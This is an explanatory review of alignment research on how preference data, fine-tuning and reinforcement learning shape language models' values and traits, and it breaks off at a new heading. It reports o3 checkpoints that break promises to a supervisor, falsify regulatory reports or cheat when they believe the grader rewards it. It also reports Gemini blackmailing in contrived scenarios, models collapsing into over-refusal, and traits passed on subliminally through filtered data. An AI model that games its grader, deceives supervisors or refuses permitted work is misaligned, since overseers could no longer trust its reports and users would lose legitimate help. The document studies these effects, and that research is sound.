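Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which each answer in a set makes others of the same kind less likely. They prompt one model to write four responses at once "that represent diverse values". This raised the share of sets with a traditional answer from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer from 30% to 53%, although the prompt named neither kind.

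For example, GPT-4o's four independent answers to "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" all began with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. When it wrote four answers together, one urged the user to spend five minutes on the task and another praised slowing down.

So the models could already write traditional answers, but rarely did so without being asked. The results now depend a good deal on the wording of the request, though. It leaves the choice of which values count as diverse to the model, and nearly half the sets still contained no survival answer.

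### What four training methods learned

To test whether the candidates affect training, the researchers built three datasets using prompts from PRISM, an existing preference dataset that focuses on values and controversial topics. In the first, Llama 3.3 70B wrote the four candidates independently. The second kept PRISM's original candidates, which came from 21 models. In the third, Llama wrote all four together, using the request for diverse values. A GPT-4o judge then chose the candidate that best expressed a given value, to simulate a person who cares only about that value.

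The study used four methods to steer two Llama models toward these choices. Prompt steering shows the model ten chosen answers as examples and changes no weights. SFT trains the model on the chosen answers, and DPO and GRPO each train the resulting model further. The next table shows how often the judge found the smaller model's answers more traditional, or more survival-oriented, than the original model's. A win rate of 50% means no change.

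| Method | Traditional: one model | Traditional: 21 models | Traditional: diverse set | Survival: one model | Survival: 21 models | Survival: diverse set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt steering | 49% | 51% | 53% | 40% | 49% | 43% |
| SFT | 50% | 56% | 70% | 47% | 61% | 74% |
| DPO | 49% | 56% | 81% | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| GRPO | 51% | 58% | 83% | 49% | 65% | 80% |

Models learned more from one model's diverse sets than from independent answers by 21 models. The diverse sets also helped with values that models already favour. With DPO, replacing one model's independent answers with diverse sets raised the smaller model's win rate from 68% to 96% for self-expression and from 53% to 70% for secular-rational values. The diverse sets did best in 31 of the 32 combinations of two models, four values and four methods. The exception in the table is prompt steering toward survival values.

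Zhang and colleagues conclude that standard methods fail to learn these preferences from independently sampled candidates. That is a little too strong, since several win rates in those columns are above 60%, but the models did learn much less. When all four candidates are alike on the value in question, the judge has to call a tie, and the winner is arbitrary.

The GRPO results show that a learner's own sampling doesn't necessarily make up for a poor set of candidates. GRPO trains on answers that the model writes itself, and the judge could score every one, but the smaller model still reached only 51% on traditional values after starting from one model's independent answers. This fits the earlier point that a model learns little about responses it seldom writes. Models trained on the independent answers tended to collapse into refusals, and the researchers used a stronger penalty to prevent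 this, which makes some of the GRPO comparisons less clean. The smaller model's penalty was four times as strong as with the diverse sets for survival values, but it was the same for traditional values, so it doesn't explain the gap between 51% and 83%.

The judge agreed with hand labels on 86% of comparisons for the first dimension and 78% for the second. Because the same judge chose the training answers and scored the results, its errors affect the comparison between datasets less than they would affect a claim about real people. The experiment used no real person's preferences and tested only two dimensions. The researchers say their evidence for the remedy is weaker than their evidence for the problem, since they have not shown that the remedy works for other values.

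### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang and colleagues then used the method to collect real judgments. Their open dataset, Community Alignment, contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries, while PRISM has 27,172 comparisons by 1,500 people. Two-thirds of the comparisons in Community Alignment are in languages other than English. In the first turn of each conversation, people chose among one default answer and three answers that were generated together to make them diverse. In later turns, the model generated all four together. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so a developer can see where people disagree instead of fitting one average weight.

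The dataset's creators still influenced what others can learn from it. They used Llama to write part of the prompt list and told it to avoid topics including politics, physical and mental health, and human rights. Judges could raise these subjects in their own prompts. All the judges needed some English, and they were more educated than the general population. The creators built subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity but could not balance them by education.

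A curator who wanted to keep a preference out of a model could use ordinary sampling and let the judges choose freely. As with other omissions, testing on held-out data would not reveal the gap. An auditor who already suspected that the gap involved religious tone could label the candidate responses for it and count the pairs that differ in tone.

### Fixed comparisons and fresh samples

GRPO generates responses during training, while DPO in its usual form learns from a fixed set of comparisons. Theorists have asked how much the data must cover in each case. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, judge a policy by its average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

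J(π) = E[r*(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r* is the judges' true score, and KL is the average of log(π/π_ref) over responses sampled from π. Suppose there are three possible responses. The starting model generates the first two equally often and never the third, so no judge has seen it. The judges like the first two equally well.

| Policy | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Difference that DPO fits |
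|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0 |
| B | 45% | 45% | 10% | 0 |
| C | 5% | 5% | 90% | 0 |

DPO compares the change in one response's log-probability with the change in the other's. These changes are equal under all three policies, so all three fit the comparisons perfectly. But policies B and C produce a response that nobody has judged. The starting model never produces that response, so the penalty in J is infinite for both policies. Song and colleagues prove that the problem remains even if DPO must also score each recorded response almost correctly. That condition rules out policy C but not a policy like B.

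They conclude that DPO needs global coverage, which means the starting model must give a reasonable probability to every response that any policy might produce. The all-policy version of the coverage coefficient measures this. If some response has a probability of one in a billion, the coefficient can reach a billion, and the guaranteed error grows in proportion to it.

In online training, a separate reward model scores new responses as the language model writes them, and the KL penalty is measured on those responses. If the reward model's scores lie between −R and R, the final policy's KL from the starting model is at most 2R/β, or 20 when R = 1 and β = 0.1. The data then need to cover only policies within that distance. This condition is weaker, but it can still be demanding. Song and colleagues note that a policy within a KL of 20 could still write some response half the time when the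 starting model's probability for it was up to e⁴⁰ times smaller, so they have to assume that such extreme ratios don't occur.

HyPO, a compromise between DPO and full online training, adds to DPO a penalty measured on the model's own unlabelled responses. In a summarization task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 rated HyPO's summaries better than human-written references 50.5% of the time, against 44.4% for DPO. HyPO's KL divergence was also lower, at 49 against 69 for DPO. HyPO still did worse than full online training.

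However, generating new responses does not recover a preference that is missing from the comparisons. In this kind of online training, the reward model is trained on the same fixed comparisons as DPO. If the responses within each comparison had the same religious tone, w_t is still arbitrary, and the reward model applies that weight to every new response. The theorem assumes that the reward model is accurate on average over the starting model's responses, and an error about responses that the starting model almost never writes hardly changes that average.

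New judgments can help. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, study a version of DPO in which judges compare a new batch of the model's responses after every update. Each update moves the model closer to the target, so the next batch covers the target better. Let C be a measure of how badly the starting model and others at a similar distance can cover the target, R the largest distance between the starting model and the target, and ε the error one is willing to accept. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors in the first term, the required numbers of comparisons are

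fixed data: C/ε²

fresh judgments: the larger of R²/ε² and C · ln(R/ε)

With C = 1,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.01, that is 10 million comparisons against 250,000. Both methods still need a first batch of about C comparisons before they learn anything useful, so neither works if the starting model practically never writes religious replies. The proof also assumes that the judge has the preferences one wants the model to learn. If another model is the judge, training converges on that model's preferences.

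Kim and colleagues also describe a sampler that avoids the dependence on C. It draws half of each batch from the current model and half from a fixed design that spreads the comparisons over all the features, and two rounds are enough. This resembles the request for diverse answers, but it comes with a guarantee. However, the designer must list the features in advance, and the guarantee doesn't cover any feature left off the list, such as religious tone.

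*Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves that when training includes the KL penalty, a policy with a higher J has better guaranteed coverage of the best policy, so improving the model also improves the data it collects. The guarantee depends heavily on β, the weight of the penalty. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 1, a policy whose J is 0.1 below the best policy's has a coverage coefficient of at most about 1.9. With β = 0.1, the upper bound for the same shortfall is in the hundreds of millions.

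### A gap that coverage does not explain

Three of the people who proved the coverage theorem later argued that coverage can't fully explain why online training works better. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) note that a model's own samples add no new information about what people prefer, because a reward model trained on the old comparisons supplies the labels. They prove that if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of reward functions, and training finds the exact optimum, DPO and online training produce the same policy, regardless of the amount of data or its coverage.

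In practice the two differ. The researchers trained models to summarize Reddit posts, using the same comparisons, starting model, optimizer and settings for both methods. For the online version, the model wrote 25 summaries per post, a reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and the worst. Online training won by 10 to 12 percentage points across the different numbers of human comparisons they tried.

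Swamy and colleagues accept that coverage contributes to the gap but give reasons to think that something else does too. Adding the KL penalty to DPO, as HyPO does, closes only part of it. Some methods with no penalty for leaving the starting model perform well. In their own experiments, the gap remained even though both versions used the same kind of penalty. They also found that nearly tripling the number of posts for online training barely helped, which counts against another explanation, that extra samples merely make the optimization easier.

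Their explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so a network can learn a good reward model from fewer comparisons than it would need to learn a good policy directly. Online training searches only for policies that are best under some simple reward, while DPO must search all policies. Consistent with this explanation, they found that a reward model much smaller than the language model picked out good summaries about as well as one of the same size.

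The explanation also predicts that the gap will disappear when judging is as hard as writing, and two experiments support this. When the task was to write a two-word summary, online training added only about one percentage point. When the reward was the overlap with a particular human-written summary, online training added nothing. Judging that overlap requires knowing the human-written summary, and anyone who knows it can write it out. Both tests changed the task considerably, so they don't exclude other causes. All the experiments also used summaries rather than questions on which people's values differ.

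*Towards Understanding the Benefits of Online Imitation Learning* reports a similar dependence on the learner when a student model imitates an expert. If the student can represent the expert's policy, training on fixed examples is enough to match the expert on arithmetic puzzles and reasoning tasks.

The equivalence proof and the coverage theorem are compatible. In the three-response example, the comparisons alone are consistent with policies A, B and C, and the two papers differ on why a real learner ends up with one of them. If Swamy and colleagues are right, a preference for simple rewards is part of the reason. A reward model trained only on secular replies might then tend to ignore religious tone, because a rule without it is simpler, and the language model would keep whatever religious or secular lean it started with. These studies did not test that prediction. A developer could test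 it by training several reward models on the same comparisons from different starting weights and checking whether they agree about replies that differ in tone.

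## Training experiments on the values language models express

Zhang and colleagues compared models before and after training. Bhatia and colleagues measured models' stances on contested topics throughout supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization to find out which stage sets those stances. They started with the base versions of Llama 3 (3 and 8 billion parameters) and Qwen 3 (4 and 8 billion), which have only learned to predict text.

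Their test has 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty. At every checkpoint, a model answered each question five times. GPT-4o then estimated how likely each answer was to be supportive, neutral or opposed. For the 250 answers on a topic, the drift in a stance is

drift = average probability after training − average probability before

For example, if a model's neutral probability on immigration rises from 0.30 to 0.68, the drift is 0.38. Two of the researchers checked 100 of GPT-4o's classifications by hand and agreed with 92% of them.

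### Two datasets for following instructions

The researchers ran supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on two popular datasets, neither of which was built to teach values. WildChat consists of real people's conversations with GPT-3.5. Alpaca consists of tasks and answers that an older OpenAI model generated from 175 human-written examples. Of the items that resembled the test questions, 72.3% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive.

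The models' stances moved toward those in their training data. On immigration, training on WildChat raised the smaller Llama's probability of a neutral stance by 0.38, while training on Alpaca raised it by 0.01 and raised the probability of a supportive stance by 0.15. The other models and topics showed the same pattern.

This comes close to the first test for quiet control, since the starting network and the algorithm stayed the same while the data changed. Dataset size doesn't explain the difference, although WildChat is more than five times as large as Alpaca. The WildChat model came close to its most neutral point after about 69,000 examples, or 9% of its training. The Alpaca model saw about 140,000 examples in three passes through its data and hardly became more neutral.

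The datasets also differ in their prompts, their style and the teacher model that wrote the answers, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered. The teacher model is a good candidate, because 62% of a sample of 500 neutral WildChat items were refusals, and GPT-3.5 was known for refusing. The first test also requires situations that neither dataset contained, but both contained items similar to the test questions, so part of the drift may be imitation of answers to those items.

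In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) varied the data used before fine-tuning. They trained models on synthetic documents discussing a specification of how the model should behave. Two models with identical fine-tuning could then adopt different values, depending on which specification their documents had discussed.

### Preference optimization with ordinary data

Bhatia and colleagues next trained their SFT models on two standard preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, each with 60,908 pairs of responses, to compare PPO, DPO and SimPO. PPO trains online with a separate reward model and a KL penalty, while DPO fits the pairs directly. SimPO resembles DPO but drops the comparison with the starting model. It mainly pushes the preferred response's average log-probability per token above the other's by a set margin.

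They conclude that this stage causes "minimal to no value drift". These are their own figures for UltraFeedback:

| Topic | PPO: support | PPO: neutral | DPO: support | DPO: neutral | SimPO: support | SimPO: neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | −0.05 | +0.07 | −0.13 | +0.11 | −0.10 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | −0.10 | +0.02 | −0.12 | +0.18 | −0.17 |
| Climate change | +0.20 | −0.18 | +0.01 | −0.10 | +0.27 | −0.24 |

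The shifts of 0.20 and 0.27 in the last row are too large to call "minimal". They are larger than the 0.15 by which Alpaca raised support for immigration, a shift the paper treats as evidence that SFT sets a model's values. It would be fairer to say that preference optimization usually changed stances less than SFT on WildChat did.

The neutral probability also fell in all nine cases. UltraFeedback's ratings reward helpfulness, so a model that had learned from WildChat to refuse may have begun refusing less often, and so become less neutral. Bhatia and colleagues did not test this explanation.

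They attribute the small size of most shifts to the pairs. In most pairs, the chosen and rejected responses took similar stances and differed in length, tone or writing style. Comparing them therefore gives little information about stance, as with the homogeneous candidate responses in the preference survey.

### Pairs with opposed stances

To check this explanation, the researchers had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts on the same 11 topics, one supporting a position and one opposing it. They made two datasets from these pairs, marking every supporting answer as preferred in one and every opposing answer as preferred in the other. The table shows how far the smaller Llama, after SFT on WildChat, moved toward the preferred stance.

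| Topic and preferred stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration, support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| Immigration, oppose | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Climate change, support | +0.05 | +0.44 | +0.24 |
| Climate change, oppose | +0.04 | +0.57 | +0.02 |
| Abortion, support | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| Abortion, oppose | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |

DPO moved the model far in whichever direction the labels pointed. PPO hardly moved it, and SimPO moved it only toward support.

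Bhatia and colleagues attribute these differences to the algorithms. PPO's penalty keeps the model near its starting point, and SimPO's training signal fades once a pair reaches the margin. They also argue that DPO strengthens a stance the model already leans toward but only partly produces one it doesn't lean toward. The immigration results fit that account, but on climate change and abortion, DPO moved the model further toward opposition than toward support.

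The learning rate may also explain the difference. The researchers used the settings that earlier work recommends for each method, and DPO's learning rate was 20 times that of PPO and SimPO. The results therefore compare three common training setups and don't show how much of the difference comes from the algorithms.

If the WildChat model almost never wrote answers opposing abortion, PPO may also have had few to reinforce. This would fit the results for the Alpaca-trained Llama model, which took sides more often. With PPO, its opposition rose by 0.42 on climate change and by 0.54 on economic policy. However, the paper prints the same drift magnitudes for the Alpaca-trained Qwen model, so at least one set must be a mistake.

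Swapping the labels on these pairs changes the reward but not the recorded responses. The effect of the data appears in the comparison with ordinary pairs, whose labels could shift the model much less in either direction.

For the third test, ordinary preference pairs contain few examples that could correct a stance, but the opposed pairs contain thousands. With DPO, the opposed pairs lowered the neutral probability on abortion by at least 0.85 in both conditions, although WildChat has 27 times as many training examples as there are pairs. Only some of WildChat's examples concern these topics, so the corrective data were not necessarily 27 times as effective, but the neutrality could clearly be removed. With the PPO recipe it barely changed, so how persistent a stance looks depends on the method used to remove it.

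### Gemini with and without its later training

These experiments used fairly small models and public data. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* (2026) addresses a similar question about production systems. The researchers ran SFT on pretrained-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, using Gemini's own data mixture. They compared the results with the production versions, which had also been through later stages such as reinforcement learning.

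The comparison covered several kinds of behaviour:

- how often a model makes the wrong decision in a one-prompt moral dilemma, and how often it appears to know that it is in a test
- how often it refuses harmless requests that look harmful, and how often it answers harmful ones unsafely
- how often it cheats when told to speed up an algorithm, with a timing script that it can't edit as the measure
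- how often other behaviours appear in its reasoning and responses to 50,000 anonymized user prompts

The SFT-only and production models scored very similarly across the tests. The team concludes that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties come from pretraining and SFT together, and that SFT is therefore a good place to intervene. It later found that simply filtering undesirable examples out of the SFT data often works poorly.

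The team warns against extending the result to other model families and says it may change in future versions of Gemini. Other models did much of the grading, and the team expects that many of the behaviours these models flagged in the user prompts were false alarms.

One reader asked how much of the effect came from pretraining alone, which the comparison doesn't show. Another asked what counts as SFT, since the term could include training a model to imitate answers it gave under special instructions. Reinforcement learning could also have influenced the SFT-only models through their data, if models already trained with it wrote some of the examples. A third reader suggested that Google's reinforcement learning for safety may be weak, in which case the lack of change is weak evidence of how well SFT's effects would survive stronger training.

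### What o3's behaviour depended on

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) found that reinforcement learning changed OpenAI's o3 model, with later versions siding more with their grader. A reward-seeking model can be distinguished only when its grader rewards something its developers don't want, so the researchers created such conflicts by changing the model's beliefs.

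First, a language model writes thousands of articles, memos and textbook passages that treat an invented claim as fact. One copy of the model under test then trains on documents in which the grader rewards some feature f and another party, such as the users, prefers its opposite. A second copy trains on documents with these preferences swapped. The measure is

grader gap = rate of f in the first copy − rate of f in the second copy

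For example, f might be using list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python, instead of loops. If the first copy uses them in 70% of its programs and the second in 40%, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that follows the users would have a negative gap, and one that ignores both would have a gap of about zero.

The experiment includes the second party because models draw inferences from what they learn. In early trials, the researchers took a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership and told it only that EU law preferred comprehensions. The model inferred that the leadership must endorse the law, so it used comprehensions.

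The main experiment covered four checkpoints from one reinforcement-learning run, three choices of coding style and 14 sets of coding tasks. Averaged over the tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training, whether the other party was the users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. When the documents set two of those other parties against each other, the gap between them changed comparatively little. The gap in the grader's favour clearly grew on short Python problems, but the evidence was mixed on some other tasks, including a set of real-world programming exercises.

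The researchers then replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, which it needed to finish its task. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing tasks at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The table shows how often the model broke its promise and the odds ratio calculated from those rates.

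| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2.1 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it trained on any documents, so the documents did not make it dishonest. It became honest when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, even though the same documents claimed that OpenAI's leadership wanted tasks finished. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar result.

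The longer paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, lists several limitations. All the o3 evidence comes from a single run without safety training, and most of the tasks were short. Training on the documents may also have had side effects. The researchers found that none of the alternative explanations they examined, such as later checkpoints absorbing documents better, adequately accounted for the trend.

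### Why the two results can both hold

Gemini and o3 had different training, which alone could explain why reinforcement learning seemed to change one and not the other. The studies also measured different things. Suppose two models each keep their promises in 91% of tests, one regardless of its beliefs about the grader and the other only because it believes the grader rewards honesty. They would score the same in the Gemini comparison but differ greatly in the o3 experiment. Running the o3 experiment on both versions of Gemini would show whether reinforcement learning changed the reasons for their behaviour.

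In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) show how SFT and reinforcement learning can each contribute. They fine-tuned a small model, Gemma 3 1B, on answers from two invented characters. Alice answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and Bob does the opposite. The questions differ only in their labels. After SFT, the model answered as each character about half the time.

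The researchers then used reinforcement learning on A questions only, with a reward for correct answers. The model became Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions, although nothing in this stage rewarded refusal. When they trained the same model on B questions instead, it became Bob. The starting model, reward and algorithm were the same in both cases, so the choice of training questions alone determined which questions the model would refuse. The setup is artificial, but it isolates the effect of data selection better than the comparison of WildChat and Alpaca does.

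In Alice's case the reward favoured one tendency over another. Two tendencies can also earn the same reward r. Let w₁ and w₂ be their probabilities and J the average reward. By the softmax formula, the θ of each tendency grows at a rate of w(r − J), so

rate of change of log(w₁/w₂) = (w₁ − w₂)(r − J)

This is positive as long as the first tendency is more common and some responses still earn less than r. The more common tendency therefore extends its lead, as Barzdukas and colleagues and *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* both prove. Suppose a model succeeds 30% of the time out of a wish to help and 20% of the time out of a wish for reward, and fails the other half of the time, earning nothing. At the start, successes split 60 to 40 between the two motives. In this simplified setting, the split is about 83 to 17 by the time failures have fallen to 1%, even though success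 earns the same reward under either motive.

So reinforcement learning can preserve or even strengthen what a model learned in SFT when the reward doesn't depend on it, and can override it when the reward does. In Gemini's case, outsiders don't know how strongly the later stages rewarded the properties the team tested.

### Whether a stated stance is a value

If values are stable tendencies of choice, a consistent stance across 50 immigration questions is some evidence of a value, but Bhatia and colleagues' scores do not rule out other explanations.

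Because a refusal counts as neutral, a model that learned from GPT-3.5 to decline political questions may score as neutral on immigration without weighing the two sides equally. The Alpaca models' support is also ambiguous, because a model that has simply learned to agree could lean toward support on all 11 topics, which include the death penalty, religion and progressive economic policy. One could ask the same model whether the country should admit more immigrants and, separately, whether it should admit fewer. A model that favours immigration would say yes only to the first question, while an agreeable one would say yes to both.

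Averaging also hides how stable the answers are. A model that firmly supports immigration on half the questions and firmly opposes it on the rest gets the same score as one that picks a side at random each time.

In the o3 results, the late checkpoint kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, but only 13% of the time when it believed the opposite. Someone who saw only the first set of runs might well have called it honest. Following the grader was the more stable tendency, so it is a better candidate for one of the model's values than honesty is. Stricter definitions exclude cases like this by requiring a value to persist when there is no approval to gain.

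A model may also fail to act on the choices it states. Tice and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, found that training on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems shifted models' behaviour towards what the documents described, and that later training weakened the effect without removing it. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) repeated part of this with a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. One copy trained on 230,000 documents in which AI systems chose well, another on 230,000 in which they chose badly, and a third on neither. All three then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, with no safety training.

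On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the three models still ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller than Tice and colleagues had found. In most of the chat tests, the models trained on documents about good and bad behaviour scored about the same. All three models had similar average scores when tested as agents. Little of the later training was aimed at correcting the documents' effect, so this isn't a clean case of the third test. But the results show that data can change a model's answers about what an AI system should do without measurably changing what the model does when given a task.

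We can't tell from Bhatia and colleagues' questions whether this is also true of their models. One test would be to ask the WildChat and Alpaca models to rank grant applications from groups on both sides of the immigration debate, and check whether the rankings follow the models' stances.

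## Experiments on removing a trait by filtering the data

If a model learns a trait from its training data, deleting the examples that show the trait and training again should remove it. This worked for some of Li and colleagues' pessimistic agents. At Google DeepMind, filtering Gemini's SFT data often had little effect, even though the model's safety-relevant traits come mostly from pretraining and SFT. A 2026 follow-up from Google DeepMind tries to explain why.

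### Replacing responses and deleting them

The follow-up examines three traits that Gemini shows after SFT:

- Date confusion is doubt that the year is really 2026. The team gave the model 800 prompts asking for summaries of documents dated 2026 and counted how often it expressed doubt.
- Blackmail is the share of runs in which the model blackmails someone in a highly contrived scenario.
- Negative emotion is the intensity of distress, from 0 to 10, that the model expresses when a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong.

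The team took 10,000 random prompts from the SFT data of Olmo 3, a model that doesn't show these traits. It then trained separate copies of a pretrained-only version of Gemini 3 Flash on these prompts, each with a different set of responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro and the Chinese models Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 each wrote one set. The fourth set was the original responses from Olmo's training data, which came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1.

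The copy trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's responses showed date confusion and blackmail, while the copy trained on Olmo's data did not. Both started from the same model and used the same prompts, so the responses must have made the difference. Students of a single named teacher generally scored higher on these traits if their teacher did, but they were less confused about dates than their teachers and more inclined to blackmail.

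The team then looked for the responses responsible. On 734 of the 10,000 prompts, the response from Gemini or the one in Olmo's data mentioned a date. The researchers either changed who answered these prompts or deleted them:

| Date prompts | All other prompts | Date confusion afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's responses | Olmo's responses | Yes |
| Olmo's responses | Gemini's responses | No |
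| Deleted | Gemini's responses | Yes |
| Deleted | Olmo's responses | No |

Blackmail followed the same pattern with 540 prompts on which either response involved role-play.

The effect on date confusion depended heavily on which responses were replaced. When the team mixed the two sets of responses at random, date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share. If that relation is close to linear, replacing a random 7.3% of Gemini's responses would remove only about 7% of the confusion, whereas replacing the 734 date responses removed the trait.

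Deleting or replacing a response removes Gemini's doubts about the date from the training data, but a replacement also shows the model how to respond to a date without doubting it. Suppose the delivery robot's operator slowed down near people everywhere, most noticeably outside the café. If the company deletes the café trips, the robot may still slow down there because it has learned the habit from the rest of the log. The robot would have evidence that it can pass the café without slowing if another driver re-recorded those trips at normal speed.

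The results for blackmail are harder to interpret. The team suspects that Gemini blackmails because it tends to role-play, but almost every replacement the team tried changed the blackmail score. Gemini's responses to just 89 prompts, chosen because one of the two responses was a refusal, raised it. The role-play prompts may therefore not affect blackmail more than other prompts do. Olmo's low score probably reflects a lack of ability, since it almost never identified the opportunity for blackmail.

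Negative emotion fell when the team switched to Olmo's prompts, and the choice of teacher made no significant difference. The emotion may come from the prompts in Gemini's own SFT data, or from frustrated responses that only those prompts produce. Pretraining seems to contribute too, because Gemini trained on Olmo's data expressed more distress than Olmo trained on the same data. *Open distillation of hereditary traits* describes a simple way to study such inherited traits with open models, for example by using the emotional Gemma 3 as a teacher.

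### Seven explanations

The team listed seven reasons why filtering might fail. The results weaken some of them, at least for date confusion and blackmail:

| Possible reason | What the results suggest |
|---|---|
| Mild examples of the trait get past the filter | Still possible |
| Subliminal learning, which passes on traits through unrelated data | Less likely, because teacher and student had different starting weights |
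| Pretraining taught the model what Gemini is like, and SFT tells it that it is Gemini | Still possible, but one shared "Gemini-ness" is unlikely because the three traits behaved differently |
| The model infers from the remaining responses what kind of assistant it is, and such an assistant would have the trait | Still possible, with mild support from the smooth effect of mixing |
| The SFT prompts leave the behaviour open, so the model falls back on pretraining | Ruled out for these two traits, but possible for negative emotion |
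| Certain prompts cause the trait, whoever answers them | Ruled out for these two traits, but possible for negative emotion |
| Pretraining fixes the trait, whatever SFT data follow | Ruled out for these two traits |

The team can't yet say whether the filter failed because mild examples carry the trait or because the model infers a character from everything its teacher wrote. A much stricter filter might help to separate these explanations. Removing more of the mild examples should eventually remove the trait if the first is right, but under the second, the trait should remain until enough of the responses come from another source.

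### Subliminal learning

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical experiment on subliminal learning. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves owls, ask it to continue lists of numbers, and discard any response that contains anything but numbers. They then train a student, which starts from the same base model as the teacher, on the remaining responses. Afterwards, the student often names the owl as its favourite animal.

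A toy model shows how this could happen. Let w be a network's list of weights, and suppose its number output is a·w and its liking for owls is b·w. The fixed lists a and b set how much each weight counts toward each output. If the teacher's weights are w + b, its number output differs from the student's by a·b. One training step of size η toward the teacher's numbers changes the student's weights by η(a·b)a, so its liking for owls changes by

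η(a·b)(b·a) = η(a·b)²

A square is never negative, so the student moves toward owls unless a·b is zero. A student from another model family has its own lists, a′ and b′, so its liking for owls changes by η(a·b)(a′·b′), which can be negative. If the two models are unrelated, these changes may cancel out over many examples.

This fits the finding in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) that hidden traits transfer much more weakly between different models. In real experiments, the teacher's trait usually comes from a prompt instead of altered weights. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue that a single steering vector (a vector added to the model's internal activations) carries the trait. Feng and colleagues describe two rival accounts. In one, raising the probability of "owl" also raises the probability of certain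 unrelated tokens. In the other, the effect comes from the rare places where teachers with different traits would continue a sequence differently.

The training method also matters. Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that favoured cats. A student named the cat as its favourite 3% of the time when they trained all its weights, and 87% of the time when they trained only a very small add-on to the weights. Restricting training increased the hidden influence, although the researchers had wondered whether it would limit it. Training all the weights needed far more data to pass on the trait.

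In phantom transfer, the teacher answers ordinary requests instead of continuing lists of numbers. The researchers might tell it to love the United Kingdom and then remove every answer that refers to the country. A language-model judge that knows the target also looks for subtle hints. The student still picks up the preference, even if it is from a different model family than the teacher. But Feng and colleagues report that later work found faint traces of the preference in such data, which human readers and language-model judges could often identify. Phantom transfer may therefore come largely from mild examples that the filter missed. Feng and colleagues also observed hidden transfer when the training data were selected from existing preference data.

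The wording of a test can also hide the result. Many of the student models answered "Qwen", the name of their own model family, when asked for a favourite animal in one word, but mentioned the teacher's animal when asked for a story.

### The effect of more data

Teacher and student can differ in many ways besides the trait under study, so it's hard to know how much of a change the trait explains. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, therefore trained a matched student for each comparison. Its data came from a teacher without the trait and had the same prompts, format and filter. They measured

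effect = trait score of the student − trait score of its matched control

With few examples, the student often learned a trait close to the teacher's, so a teacher that loved tigers might produce a student that loved lions. The intended animal gained more than every alternative for only 2 of 16 animals with 1,000 lists of numbers, but for 14 of 16 with 40,000 lists.

Dong and colleagues kept the training set at 60,000 rows and varied how many were distinct. The effect grew with the number of distinct examples, so the amount of training alone does not explain it.

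Another experiment used a teacher with an "evil" system prompt. On 300 open-ended test prompts, language-model judges rated 2.0% of the control student's responses unsafe. For students of the evil teacher, the rate was 10.7% after training on 10,000 lists of numbers and 33.7% after training on 40,000. Human judges gave similar ratings. A company that audits a small pilot dataset could therefore miss a trait that appears after training on the full dataset.

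Traits also passed between model families, though preferences passed less strongly. Dong and colleagues told a Qwen teacher that it was GPT, removed all model names from its output, and trained a Gemma student on what remained. With 100,000 examples, the student ranked GPT as its most likely identity. So different starting weights are weaker evidence against subliminal learning in Gemini than the Google DeepMind team suggests. But each Gemini copy trained on only 10,000 examples, and none of the five identities Dong and colleagues tested ranked first with fewer than 20,000.

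### Agents trained on filtered trajectories

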